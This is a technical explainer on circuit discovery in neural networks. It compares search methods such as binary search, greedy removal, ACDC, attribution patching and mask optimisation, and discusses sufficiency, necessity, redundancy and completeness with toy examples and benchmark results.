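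Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied inputs instead of circuits, asking how many parts of an image a fixed digit classifier needs to keep all its predictions unchanged. The classifier was a decision tree that received each image as 16 blocks, with four possible values per block. It needed 11 blocks for 510 distinct held-out images, but 15 for all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible combinations. Both numbers are exact minimums, so the gap cannot come from a failed search.

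Simas also proves that checking whether even one input can be removed is intractable in general, unless P = NP. The check was feasible for this classifier because its tree has only 121 leaves, each of which gives a single prediction for a whole block of input combinations. Comparing the leaves settled the question for all 4.3 billion combinations without running the classifier on each one. Trained neural networks do not come with such a list of leaves, and nobody has yet identified a structure in them that would make global circuit search similarly easy.

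## What do the available search methods find?

No known method finds the smallest sufficient circuit quickly in every network, so researchers accept weaker results. A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one component whose removal is known to make it insufficient, and finding one takes only a few tests. Meeting stricter definitions of minimality requires many more tests or a test with special properties. The methods researchers use on language models have few guarantees of any kind.

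### Binary search

Adolfi and colleagues find a quasi-minimal circuit in much the same way that people find a word in a dictionary, by repeatedly opening it in the middle:

1. Put the n components in a fixed order.
2. List the circuits that remain after removing the first 0, 1, 2, …, n components. The circuit with nothing removed is the whole model, so it passes the faithfulness test. Assume that the circuit with everything removed fails.
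3. Test the circuit halfway between the passing one and the failing one. If it passes, it becomes the new passing circuit. If it fails, it becomes the new failing circuit.
4. Repeat step 3 until the two circuits are next to each other in the list.
5. Return the passing circuit and the one component that the failing circuit lacks.

That component is a breaking point, because removing it turns a pass into a failure. Each test halves the remaining range, so the search needs about log₂ n tests, or about 15 for the 32,000 edges in the graph of GPT-2 small.

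In the two-path example with x = 1 and the order A, B, the whole model outputs 1 and the empty circuit outputs 0. The only circuit between them is {B}, which outputs 1 and passes. The search therefore returns {B} after one test, with B as the breaking point. With the order B, A it would return {A}.

With x = 0, the empty circuit also passes, which violates the assumption in step 2. The search never checks that assumption, so it still returns {B} and reports B as the breaking point, although removing B changes nothing. Testing the empty circuit first would prevent the error. In Adolfi and colleagues' proof, the last circuit in the list has no neurons, not even an output neuron, so it can't match the model. But the search may then report the output neuron as the breaking point, and removing that neuron would break any circuit. The assumption can also fail in trained networks. In one experiment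 on handwritten digits, Hadad and colleagues obtained an empty circuit that passed their test and left it out of their results.

The size of the circuit depends heavily on the order of the neurons. Suppose only one of 1,000 hidden neurons matters. If that neuron comes last, the search removes the other 999 and returns it alone after ten tests. If it comes first, every test fails, and the search returns the whole model after nine tests. Both results are quasi-minimal. Adolfi and colleagues suggest choosing the order with a rule of thumb, such as one based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each neuron.

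### Greedy removal

Greedy removal, the search behind Hadad and colleagues' certified circuits, goes through the components one at a time and removes each one if the circuit still passes the test without it. A single pass over n components takes n tests. The repeated version keeps making passes over the remaining components until a pass removes nothing. If each pass removes only one component, this takes up to n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 tests.

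| Method | Tests for 31 neurons | Tests for 32,000 edges | Guarantee for any test that the empty circuit fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 5 | 15 | returns a quasi-minimal circuit and a breaking point |
| One greedy pass | 31 | 32,000 | passes through a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Repeated greedy passes | up to 496 | up to 512 million | returns a locally minimal circuit |

These numbers matter most when each test is slow. On the 31-neuron digit classifier, one greedy pass with a proof at every step took about ten minutes, or 20 seconds per test. At that rate, 496 tests would take almost three hours.

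Hadad and colleagues prove only that a single pass goes through a quasi-minimal circuit, not that it ends with one. A small change to the two-path example shows that it may not. Suppose the model has a third hidden neuron, N = ReLU(x), with a weight of −1 to the output, so that the output is 1 when A + B − N is at least 1. For x = 1 the sum is 1, and the model still outputs 1. A pass in the order A, B, N keeps A because B − N = 0 is too small, and keeps B for the same reason. It then removes N because A + B = 2 is enough. The result, {A, B}, has no breaking point, since either neuron suffices without the other. A second pass removes A and leaves {B}.

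Repeated passes can stop making progress too. The earlier network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x is already locally minimal, so greedy removal keeps all three hidden nodes no matter how many passes it makes, even though the first two cancel and could be removed together.

Testing pairs as well would solve this case but not the general problem. If four nodes compute x, x, −2x and x, removing any one or two of them changes the output, but removing the first three does not. Binary search has a weaker guarantee but can return a smaller circuit, because it removes components in blocks. In the earlier case, if the order is first node, second node, third node, output node, its first test removes the cancelling pair and passes, and the search ends with the third node and the output node.

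Greedy searches with different tests can still return similar circuits if they use the same order. Hadad and colleagues searched the digit classifier twice from the last layer to the first, once with a test on sampled images and once with a proof covering the region around them. At a radius of 0.01, requiring a proof mostly added neurons. On average, the certified circuits included 4.1 neurons that were not in the sampled circuits and left out only 0.8 that were.

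### Monotone tests

If the test is monotone, meaning that adding components never makes a passing circuit fail, a single greedy pass returns a subset-minimal circuit. Any smaller circuit inside the result lacks some component c that the pass kept. The pass kept c because removing c left a circuit that failed the test. The smaller circuit is contained in that failing circuit, so it fails too.

Further passes are then unnecessary. Binary search can also find each component that the greedy pass would keep without testing every component in between, because the passing circuits in each list all come before the failing ones. Finding a circuit of 68 edges among 32,000 would take roughly 1,000 tests instead of 32,000.

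The order in which a pass tests components still affects the result. The earlier network outputs 1 when 2P + Q + R is at least 2. A pass that tests P first removes it and ends with {Q, R}, while a pass that tests P last ends with {P}.

Many ordinary tests are not monotone. In the two-path example with N, {A} passes but {A, N} fails. Language models also have components that make the right answer less likely, including some attention heads in Wang and colleagues' name-completion circuit.

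Hadad and colleagues describe a class of tests that are always monotone. The test combines their two robustness requirements. For every input z in a region Z, and for every set of outside values that the model produces on some input z′ in a region Z′, the circuit's output must stay within δ of M(z). The test is monotone if it meets two conditions:

- Z lies inside Z′.
- The activations that the model produces on Z′ are *closed under concatenation*. If some components take certain values on one input in Z′, and other components take certain values on another, then a single input in Z′ must produce all those values together.

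Adding a component to a circuit replaces the component's borrowed value with the value it computes inside the circuit. Under these conditions, that value and the borrowed values of the other components form a combination already included among the smaller circuit's cases. The larger circuit therefore has no new cases, and its largest error can't be greater than the smaller circuit's.

Closure under concatenation is a demanding condition. The two-path example fails it because A is 1 on one input and B is 0 on the other, but no input produces both values together. The condition is even harder to meet in networks with several layers, because each layer determines the next. Closure requires the first layer's activations on one input to occur together with the second layer's activations on any other input, which is possible only if the second layer is constant over Z′. The digit classifier in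 Hadad and colleagues' experiments has two hidden layers, so unless the second is constant over the region, their theorem does not guarantee that the greedy circuits are subset-minimal.

The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the outside values in the two-path example can come from either input, only {A, B} passes, and the test is monotone even though closure does not hold.

### Hitting sets and the smallest circuit

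To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues start from *blocking sets*, which are sets of components whose removal from the full model makes the test fail. If the test is monotone, any circuit that lacks every member of a blocking set also fails, so every sufficient circuit contains at least one member of each blocking set.

Conversely, any circuit that contains a member of every blocking set is sufficient. If it failed, the components outside it would form a blocking set, and the circuit would contain no member of that set. The smallest sufficient circuit is therefore the smallest set that contains a member of every blocking set, which computer scientists call a *minimum hitting set*.

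In the two-path example, with zero ablation and both inputs, the test fails only if A and B are both removed, so the only blocking set is {A, B}. The minimum hitting sets are {A} and {B}, which are the two smallest circuits. In the network with P, Q and R, the blocking sets are {P, Q}, {P, R} and {P, Q, R}. The minimum hitting set is {P}, so this method finds the circuit that a greedy pass misses if it removes P first.

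The search for blocking sets tests single components, then pairs, triples and so on, skipping any set that contains a known blocking set. After each size, a solver computes a minimum hitting set for the blocking sets found so far. If the hitting set passes the faithfulness test, it is a smallest circuit. If it fails, its size is still a lower bound on the size of any sufficient circuit. In the two-path example, no single component is a blocking set, so the hitting set is empty and fails. The search then finds the blocking pair {A, B}, and the hitting set {A} passes.

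Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-complete, but solvers often find one quickly. Testing the sets takes more computation because there are so many. A network with 34 components has 6,579 sets of one, two or three components. The tests are independent, so Hadad and colleagues ran them in parallel on 14 processors. With 32,000 edges, there are more than five trillion sets of three.

Hadad and colleagues compared the three approaches on 50 images of digits, using the combined robustness test. Binary search was the fastest but returned the largest circuits. A greedy pass took longer and returned smaller ones. The hitting-set method was the slowest and came closest to the smallest possible size. Some greedy circuits were as small as the lower bound, and some hitting sets passed the test. No circuit was smaller than its bound, which is consistent with the test being monotone. But the bound also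 assumes monotonicity, so calling these circuits "certified" as the smallest overstates the evidence.

### ACDC

The best-known automatic method for language models is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), a greedy edge-removal algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. It works backwards from the output through the edges of the graph. For each edge, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt and measures how much further the circuit's output moves from the model's, for example in KL divergence. If the increase is below a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge. It then tests the next edge on the circuit that remains.

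ACDC's threshold τ limits how much each removal can increase the KL divergence, not the total increase. With τ = 0.01, 500 removals that each add 0.009 would bring the KL divergence to 4.5. So ACDC doesn't guarantee that its final circuit is sufficient at a tolerance chosen in advance, and a researcher has to check this afterwards.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. It runs in polynomial time, so they think it is unlikely to solve the problems they proved hard, including the search for a minimal sufficient circuit. They use this to explain why ACDC sometimes gives interesting results, and why its circuits can be unfaithful, contain unnecessary parts or vary greatly between tasks and settings.

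This reading is right that a breaking point is much easier to find than a minimal circuit, but it fits ACDC only loosely. A single pass can end with a circuit that has no breaking point, as the example with N shows, and the circuit may not even be sufficient, because τ applies to each step rather than to the total. However, a greedy pass with a fixed total tolerance and a monotone test would return a subset-minimal circuit, which is much better than a quasi-minimal one. A researcher who wanted only a quasi-minimal circuit could find one by binary search, with 15 tests instead of 32,000.

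The complexity argument is also incomplete, because ACDC has no size limit, and it is still unknown how hard it is to find a minimal circuit without one. Much of the variation in results could instead come from the order of the edges and the choice of τ.

### Attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model for every edge it considers, and it can't run these tests in parallel because each depends on earlier removals. *Attribution patching* replaces the tests with an estimate. Let a be an activation on the clean prompt, a′ the same activation on the corrupted prompt, and L the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference. The estimated effect of patching is

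(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a,

where the gradient ∂L/∂a is the rate at which L changes with a on the clean prompt. This is a first-order estimate, which assumes that L continues to change at that rate all the way from a to a′. One run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give an estimate for every edge. Researchers then keep the edges with the highest scores. The version for edges is called edge attribution patching (EAP).

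In the two-path example, such a score can fail to show that the circuit needs at least one of the two neurons. If we replace the output's step function with min(A + B, 1), the outputs for x = 0 and x = 1 stay the same. When x = 1, A + B is 2, where the function is flat, so the gradient is zero and both neurons score zero. These scores are correct for each neuron alone, because removing either one changes nothing. But a search that dropped both would return the empty circuit, which fails. Greedy removal avoids this mistake because it tests B again after removing A.

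In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) measure this kind of dependence as an interaction, the effect of patching two edges together minus the sum of their separate effects. Patching both neurons with their values from x = 0 changes the output by −1, while patching either alone leaves it unchanged. The interaction is therefore −1, and a first-order estimate has no term for it.

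A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean run. As A and B rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, so both neurons now receive the same non-zero score. The scores show that A and B matter, but not that either one would be enough on its own.

### Optimising a mask

Edge Pruning and an older method, Subnetwork Probing, turn the search into an optimisation problem. Each edge gets a number m between 0 and 1, called its mask. The edge then carries m times its clean value plus 1 − m times its replacement value. The method adjusts all the masks together by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce a quantity, here

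(average distance between circuit and model) + λ · (sum of the masks).

A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. At the end, the method rounds the masks to 0 or 1.

Adjusting the masks together can remove nodes that greedy removal cannot. With masks m₁, m₂ and m₃, the output of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x becomes (m₁ − m₂ + m₃)x. The first two masks can shrink together from 1 to 0 without changing the output, whereas greedy removal would have to switch off one node before the other, which changes the output.

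Rounding the masks can also produce a circuit that is too large or too small. In the two-path example with the output min(A + B, 1) and zero ablation, masks of 0.5 and 0.5 match the model exactly and have the same sum as masks of 1 and 0. Rounding both up keeps an unnecessary neuron, and rounding both down leaves the empty circuit. Practical versions therefore push the masks towards 0 or 1 during the optimisation, but they still don't guarantee any grade of minimality.

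### Benchmark comparisons

The original papers compared these methods on a few tasks with various measures, and their rankings are now mostly of historical interest. The paper that introduced EAP, for example, gave its ranking in its title, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced a common standard, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers name completion, arithmetic, a simple multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and include one that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. For each prompt, the values outside the circuit come from a fixed second prompt.

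A method's score on the benchmark depends on the circuits it finds at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. Each circuit gets a faithfulness score f, which is 0 if its average logit difference matches the empty circuit's and 1 if it matches the full model's. The area under the curve of f against circuit size is the *circuit performance ratio* (CPR), where higher is better. The area between the curve and the line f = 1 is the *circuit–model distance* (CMD), where 0 is best. If f were 1.3 over half the range of sizes and 0.7 over the other half, the CPR would be 1, the same as for a perfect match, but the CMD would be 0.3.

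Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and mask optimisation performed best, but this ranking depends little on how the methods perform on very small circuits. Each score is an area computed over the percentage of edges on a linear scale, so circuits with more than half the edges determine half of the score, and circuits with less than 10% determine only about a tenth.

Later work has mostly refined the attribution methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition that used the benchmark, describes two techniques as particularly effective: combining several methods, and filtering out components whose contribution to the behaviour is unstable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* replaces the gradient calculation in the benchmark's two best attribution methods with a rule called RelP, and reports that RelP works well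 for edges between large components in Llama 3.1.

Nobody knows the right edges in an ordinary trained model, so none of these scores measures whether a method has found them. In 2026 Tan and colleagues compared older methods on 16 small transformers trained to follow known programs, so the intended circuit was known. The models had between 110 and 1,520 edges. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the known circuit above a random edge from outside it. Precision is the share of selected edges that belong to the known circuit, and recall is the share of the known circuit's edges that the method selected. For precision and recall, no method could select more edges than the known circuit contains. CMD is an average over the 16 models, and the other figures are medians.

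| Method | AUROC | CMD | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.043 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.168 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.054 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 0.855 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Subnetwork Probing on nodes | 0.848 | 0.138 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

ACDC did better than EAP on every measure except recall, contrary to the title of the earlier paper. But the ranking depends partly on the scoring. EAP-IG had the highest median when Tan and colleagues calculated AUROC from the benchmark's ten circuit sizes instead of all possible thresholds. These models are also tiny, and ACDC's one-by-one tests require much more computation in large ones.

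Even the best methods recovered less than 60% of the known circuit in the median case. This is compatible with an AUROC above 0.95, because the median circuit contains only 5.7% of the edges. If a few per cent of the other edges rank too high, they can outnumber the correct ones near the top of the list.

Tan and colleagues also trained a graph neural network, which takes graphs as input, on 25 examples with known circuits so that it could predict circuits in new models. It needs no separate search for each model, but its precision (0.534) and recall (0.462) were lower than those of ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG.

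Subnetwork Probing on edges had almost the best CMD but found less than half of the known circuit. This may be partly because CMD gives most weight to large circuits, while precision and recall are measured here on small ones. Tan and colleagues also point out that a subgraph can preserve a model's behaviour without containing the edges of the known circuit.

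## Is a sufficient circuit responsible for the behaviour?

In the two-path example, the circuit with only hidden neuron A is sufficient, yet removing A from the model changes nothing, because B turns the output on without it. Researchers often call a circuit "responsible" for a behaviour, which can mean at least three things:

- **Sufficiency:** the circuit produces the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated.
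- **Influence:** overwriting the circuit's activations in the full model changes the behaviour.
- **Necessity:** the behaviour cannot occur without the circuit, because every sufficient circuit in the model uses some part of it.

The table applies these claims to three small networks from earlier sections, with x = 1 and zero ablation. In the chain, the input feeds E, E feeds L, and L feeds the output.

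| Components | Sufficient | Influential | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the two-path example | yes | no | no |
| A and B in the two-path example | yes | yes | yes |
| E in the chain | no | yes | yes |
| the first node of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x | yes | yes | no |

In the last row, removing the first node leaves −x + x = 0, so the node has influence. It isn't necessary, because the third node gives x on its own.

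Necessity implies influence, because if the behaviour survived the removal of some components, the rest of the model would be a sufficient circuit that uses none of them. The table gives a counterexample to every other implication between the three claims.

### Two meanings of "sufficient"

Some papers use "sufficient" to describe influence on a model's output. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) discusses a common case in which activation patching on a set of components shifts the output, and researchers then report the set as *the* mechanism. In the paper's terms, the experiment shows that intervening on the set is sufficient to shift the output on average. It doesn't show that the set is necessary or that it is the only one with this effect. It also doesn't show that the set could produce the behaviour alone, which is what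 "sufficient circuit" means in the definition C(x) = M(x).

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, turn the patching sense into a score. They study how language models choose between "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Let G be the average log of the ratio between the probabilities of the two verbs. For a set of components,

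sufficiency = (G_base − G_swapped) / (G_base − G_source),

where G_base and G_source are the values for the two sentences, and G_swapped is the value for the base sentence when the components take their activations from the source sentence. The score is 1 if swapping the components has the same effect as swapping the sentences. Yao and colleagues prefer it to a test of the circuit in isolation because they often study single components, for which it is hard to say what the rest of the circuit is.

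In the two-path example, with the output in place of G, the score for A depends on the direction of the swap. With base x = 0 and source x = 1, swapping A turns the output on, so the score is (0 − 1)/(0 − 1) = 1. With base x = 1 and source x = 0, swapping A leaves the output on because B keeps it on, so the score is (1 − 1)/(1 − 0) = 0.

*Denoising* restores clean activations in a corrupted run, and *noising* inserts corrupted activations in a clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes denoising as a test of what is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of what is necessary to maintain it. Its example is a circuit that recognises the words "Nobel Peace", in which an attention head passes information to a neuron. Noising finds the word embeddings, the head and the neuron, while denoising finds only the neuron because everything earlier acts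 through it.

A component can therefore be sufficient to restore a behaviour without being sufficient to produce it on its own. In the chain, restoring L turns the output on, but a circuit that contains L without E receives no signal from the input and always outputs 0.

Patching and ablation can also disagree about how much a component matters, as they did for the nearly constant neurons that Yavuz found in Qwen3-0.6B. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in its model, patching's effect depends on the difference between a component's activations on the two prompts, while ablation's effect depends on the activation itself; neither quantity limits the other.

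Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half were worded loosely enough for readers to take them as stronger than the evidence allowed. They also classify necessity as a counterfactual claim about what the model would have done on the same prompt without the component, which they consider hard to verify. That seems too pessimistic for a network whose weights are available, because anyone can rerun the prompt with the component ablated. It is harder to decide what value to put in the component's place and which other components to hold fixed.

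### Redundancy and backups

Something passes the everyday "but-for" test of causation if the effect would not have happened without it. When x = 1, neurons A and B each fail this test, although the output depends on the pair. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines overdetermination as a case where something counts as a cause under a theory but fails the but-for test.

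Halpern and Pearl's definition of an *actual cause* handles such cases better. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses the modified form of this definition, in which a set of variables is an actual cause if changing it prevents the outcome while some other variables stay at their actual values, and no smaller part of the set meets this condition. With x = 1, changing A alone does not turn the output off, whether or not B is held at 1, but changing both neurons does. The actual cause among the hidden neurons is therefore the pair, and each neuron is only part of it.

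*Preemption* is a different kind of redundancy. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes it as a case in which two routes could each have produced the outcome, but only one operates because something prevents the other. The two-path example becomes such a case if A = ReLU(x) as before but B = ReLU(x − A). When x = 1, A is 1 and B is 0. Removing A raises B to 1, so the output stays on. Removing A while holding B at its actual value of 0 turns the output off, so A alone is an actual cause.

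This network is a serious problem for the view that a sufficient circuit is responsible for the behaviour. The circuit containing only B matches the model on both inputs under zero ablation, but in the intact model B is always 0 and contributes nothing.

Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads called *name movers* copy the right name to the output in the name-completion task. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Their circuit includes the eight heads that had the strongest effect after the removal, as "backup name movers". They suggest that the backups result from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

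Tests on single components tend to miss backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* finds them more reliably by measuring how much each head's effect grows after the three name movers are removed. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) concludes that methods based on ablation probably miss many components, and suggests that backups are easier to find than overdetermined pathways. Once researchers know the main components, they can remove them and see which components take over. The original two-path example offers no such starting point, because removing either neuron alone has no effect.

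It is disputed whether backup heads repair anything. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the compensation comes from a connection already active in the intact model, where these heads counteract the name movers. Removing the name movers stops this counteraction. B's connection from A works the same way, since its weight is −1 whether or not A is removed.

### Completeness and minimality

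Wang and colleagues proposed two conditions beyond faithfulness to deal with redundancy. Let F be a circuit's average score on the task, and let C∖K be the circuit C without the components in K. A circuit is *complete* if

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

is small for every subset K of C. The circuit must match the intact model, and must still match it after the same components are removed from both.

A circuit is *minimal* in their sense if, for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components in C for which

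|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. In other words, every component has to matter after some other removal. The main text of the paper omits K from the first term, but its worked example and a figure caption use the formula given here.

In the two-path example, let F be the output for x = 1. The circuit {A} is not complete, because removing K = {A} leaves the circuit empty with a score of 0, while the model still contains B and scores 1. The pair {A, B} is complete because it is the whole model. It is also minimal in Wang and colleagues' sense, because once B is removed, removing A lowers the score from 1 to 0, and the same is true with A and B swapped.

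| Circuit | Sufficient | Complete | Minimal (Wang and colleagues) | Subset-minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} or {B} | yes | no | yes | yes |
| {A, B} | yes | yes | yes | no |

Wang and colleagues' minimality excludes components that never matter but allows spare ones, as it has to if a complete circuit is to pass.

Completeness is hard to test because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads with the same function, and subsets that a greedy search built to maximize the mismatch. The random subsets and the classes gave only small mismatches. The greedy search found a subset with a mismatch of 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit is not complete.

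They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. A test of average sufficiency would have ranked the simpler circuit higher, even though removing random heads or whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

### What the behaviour cannot do without

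Adolfi and colleagues define separate search problems for influence and necessity. Given a network M, an input x and a size limit u, the task in Bounded Local Circuit Ablation is to find at most u neurons whose removal changes M(x). These sets, such as {A, B} in the two-path example, are the blocking sets that Hadad and colleagues use to find the smallest circuit.

The same paper describes necessary circuits in two ways that do not agree. A figure caption describes them as the units that all minimal sufficient circuits share. The formal problem is to find a set of at most k neurons that includes at least one neuron from every sufficient circuit. In the two-path example, the minimal circuits are {A} and {B}, which share no hidden neuron, so the caption's version gives the empty set. The formal version gives {A, B}, because a set with only one of these neurons would include none from the other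 circuit.

The formal version is more useful when there is redundancy, because removing a necessary set in this sense disables every sufficient circuit, whereas removing the empty set does nothing. If all minimal circuits share a neuron, that neuron is a necessary set by itself.

A blocking set need not be necessary. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, the first node is a blocking set because removing it alone can change the output, but it isn't necessary because removing both ReLU nodes leaves the output unchanged. Blocking sets and necessary sets are the same when the test is monotone. Without that assumption, a drop in performance after ablation is evidence that the ablated components influence the behaviour, but not that they are necessary for it.

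Adolfi and colleagues also define a test of robustness, which checks whether the output stays the same no matter which k or fewer neurons are removed from a given set H. For H = {A, B} and x = 1, the output stays the same for k = 1 but not for k = 2. The test measures how much redundancy supports a behaviour.

None of these problems is easy in general. Finding a small blocking set for one input is NP-complete, and finding a small necessary set is NP-hard. Robustness is fixed-parameter tractable when H is small, so researchers can exhaustively check a short list of suspected backups.

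### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces incompleteness to how components combine. It sorts a node's incoming connections into three types. In an AND gate, the node responds only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, as in the two-path example. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately.

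| Gate | Edges that noising finds | Edges that denoising finds |
|---|---|---|
| AND | all | one or none |
| OR | one or none | all |
| ADDER | all | all |

Noising misses part of an OR gate because, when one input is noised, the others keep the node active. Greedy searches therefore keep only one edge, and first-order estimates may find none. Denoising misses part of an AND gate because restoring one input isn't enough to activate the node.

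Most search methods use only noising. To reproduce the output with as few edges as possible, a circuit needs every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge from each OR gate. For its removal to make the model fail, a circuit needs every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one from each AND gate. Chen and colleagues call this second property completeness, but it is a form of influence and differs from Wang and colleagues' condition.

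To solve this, they run the search in both directions and combine the effects. They tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks, three search methods and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuits damaged performance more than removing noising circuits of the same size, and the combined circuits were about as faithful. In the name-completion task, the OR gates mostly received edges from heads with the same function, as expected of interchangeable parts, while the AND gates joined heads with different functions.

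Chen and colleagues also label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. Taken literally, this rule gives wrong labels when the search is greedy. In the two-path example, a greedy noising search keeps one neuron, say B, and denoising keeps both. The rule then labels A as part of an OR gate and B as part of an ADDER.

Some nodes fit none of the three types. The earlier network with P, Q and R outputs 1 if P is on, or if Q and R are both on. Noising one neuron at a time finds nothing, and denoising one at a time finds only P. Removing P leaves Q and R, which still turn the output on, so even the combined result of noising and denoising is incomplete. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical, since the extra edges do not make a circuit more faithful.

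### Tests on known circuits

In 2024, Shi and colleagues made one of the first attempts to test such claims statistically, on the six circuits described earlier. In their equivalence test, they checked whether the circuit and the model were equally likely to outperform each other on a random example. In their independence test, they removed the circuit and checked whether the remaining network's score was still statistically related to the model's. In their minimality test, they compared the effect of removing each of the circuit's edges with the effect of removing an edge from a randomly added path.

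No circuit in the two-path example could pass all three tests. The circuit {A} fails the independence test because B still matches the model perfectly after A is removed. The pair {A, B} fails the minimality test because removing either neuron alone changes nothing. Failing these tests may therefore reflect redundancy in the model rather than a poor choice of circuit.

Shi and colleagues also found that removing the circuit always did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But for name completion and later years, overwriting the *whole* model with activations from a corrupted prompt did less damage than overwriting only the circuit. A likely reason is that a fully overwritten model gives its answer to the corrupted prompt, while a partly overwritten one mixes signals from two prompts and can end up further from the original behaviour. The anomaly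 disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

More recent studies often test sufficiency and influence separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends showing that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

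In some removal tests, the behaviour largely disappears. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed their token-copying circuits, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 and to 0.44% for the other six. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) examines how four models determine whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing, as in "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person. Circuits with between 1.74% and 13% of the edges recovered at least 85% of the difference between matched sentences. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges cut the recovered share to less than 10% in every model, while removing other sets of 20 had much less effect.

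Punzo and colleagues then removed the circuit and searched the rest of the model for a backup, but found no strong one. This is better evidence than ablation alone that the circuit is necessary, though a search without guarantees can miss a backup. They do not claim that the circuit is complete or unique.

### Is the circuit specific to the task?

A component can be necessary for a behaviour without explaining much about it. Cutting a computer's power stops its spreadsheet program, but the power supply doesn't explain how the program works. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani therefore propose two more requirements. A circuit should be *consistent*, meaning that mostly the same components appear for different examples of a task, and *specific*, meaning that removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

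The researchers tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, name completion, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions. They searched for circuits once with attention heads and MLP blocks as units and once with single MLP neurons, using two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the units by attribution score and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the units kept for at least half of the examples.

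To test whether a circuit mattered, they set it to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Removing many components harms a model whatever they do, so the comparison was a random set from outside the circuit, with the same size and the same mix of component types:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

If the intact model scores 80%, and it scores 60% without the random set and 20% without the circuit, the result is (60 − 20)/80 = 50%. This result measures only the circuit's influence, since it doesn't rule out other sufficient circuits. It was clearly positive for circuits of heads and blocks on every task except Boolean logic.

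Specificity is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop when the other five tasks' circuits are removed. In the table, reuse is the median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

| Units | Method | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
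| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent but barely specific. For example, removing the addition circuit harmed another task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Circuits of neurons were specific but inconsistent. Name completion was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. In a preliminary test on one Gemma model, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons.

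The low specificity comes from overlap between the circuits for different tasks. In Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks had 17 components in common, 14 of them MLP blocks. In the Gemma models, each circuit contained 23 components, about a tenth of the model's 234. MLP blocks made up more than 93% of the EAP-IG circuits, but each model has only 26 such blocks, so two of these circuits could hardly avoid sharing most of their components.

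Li and Subramani also removed the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not another's. This usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit contained them. The exception was addition, where removing its components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

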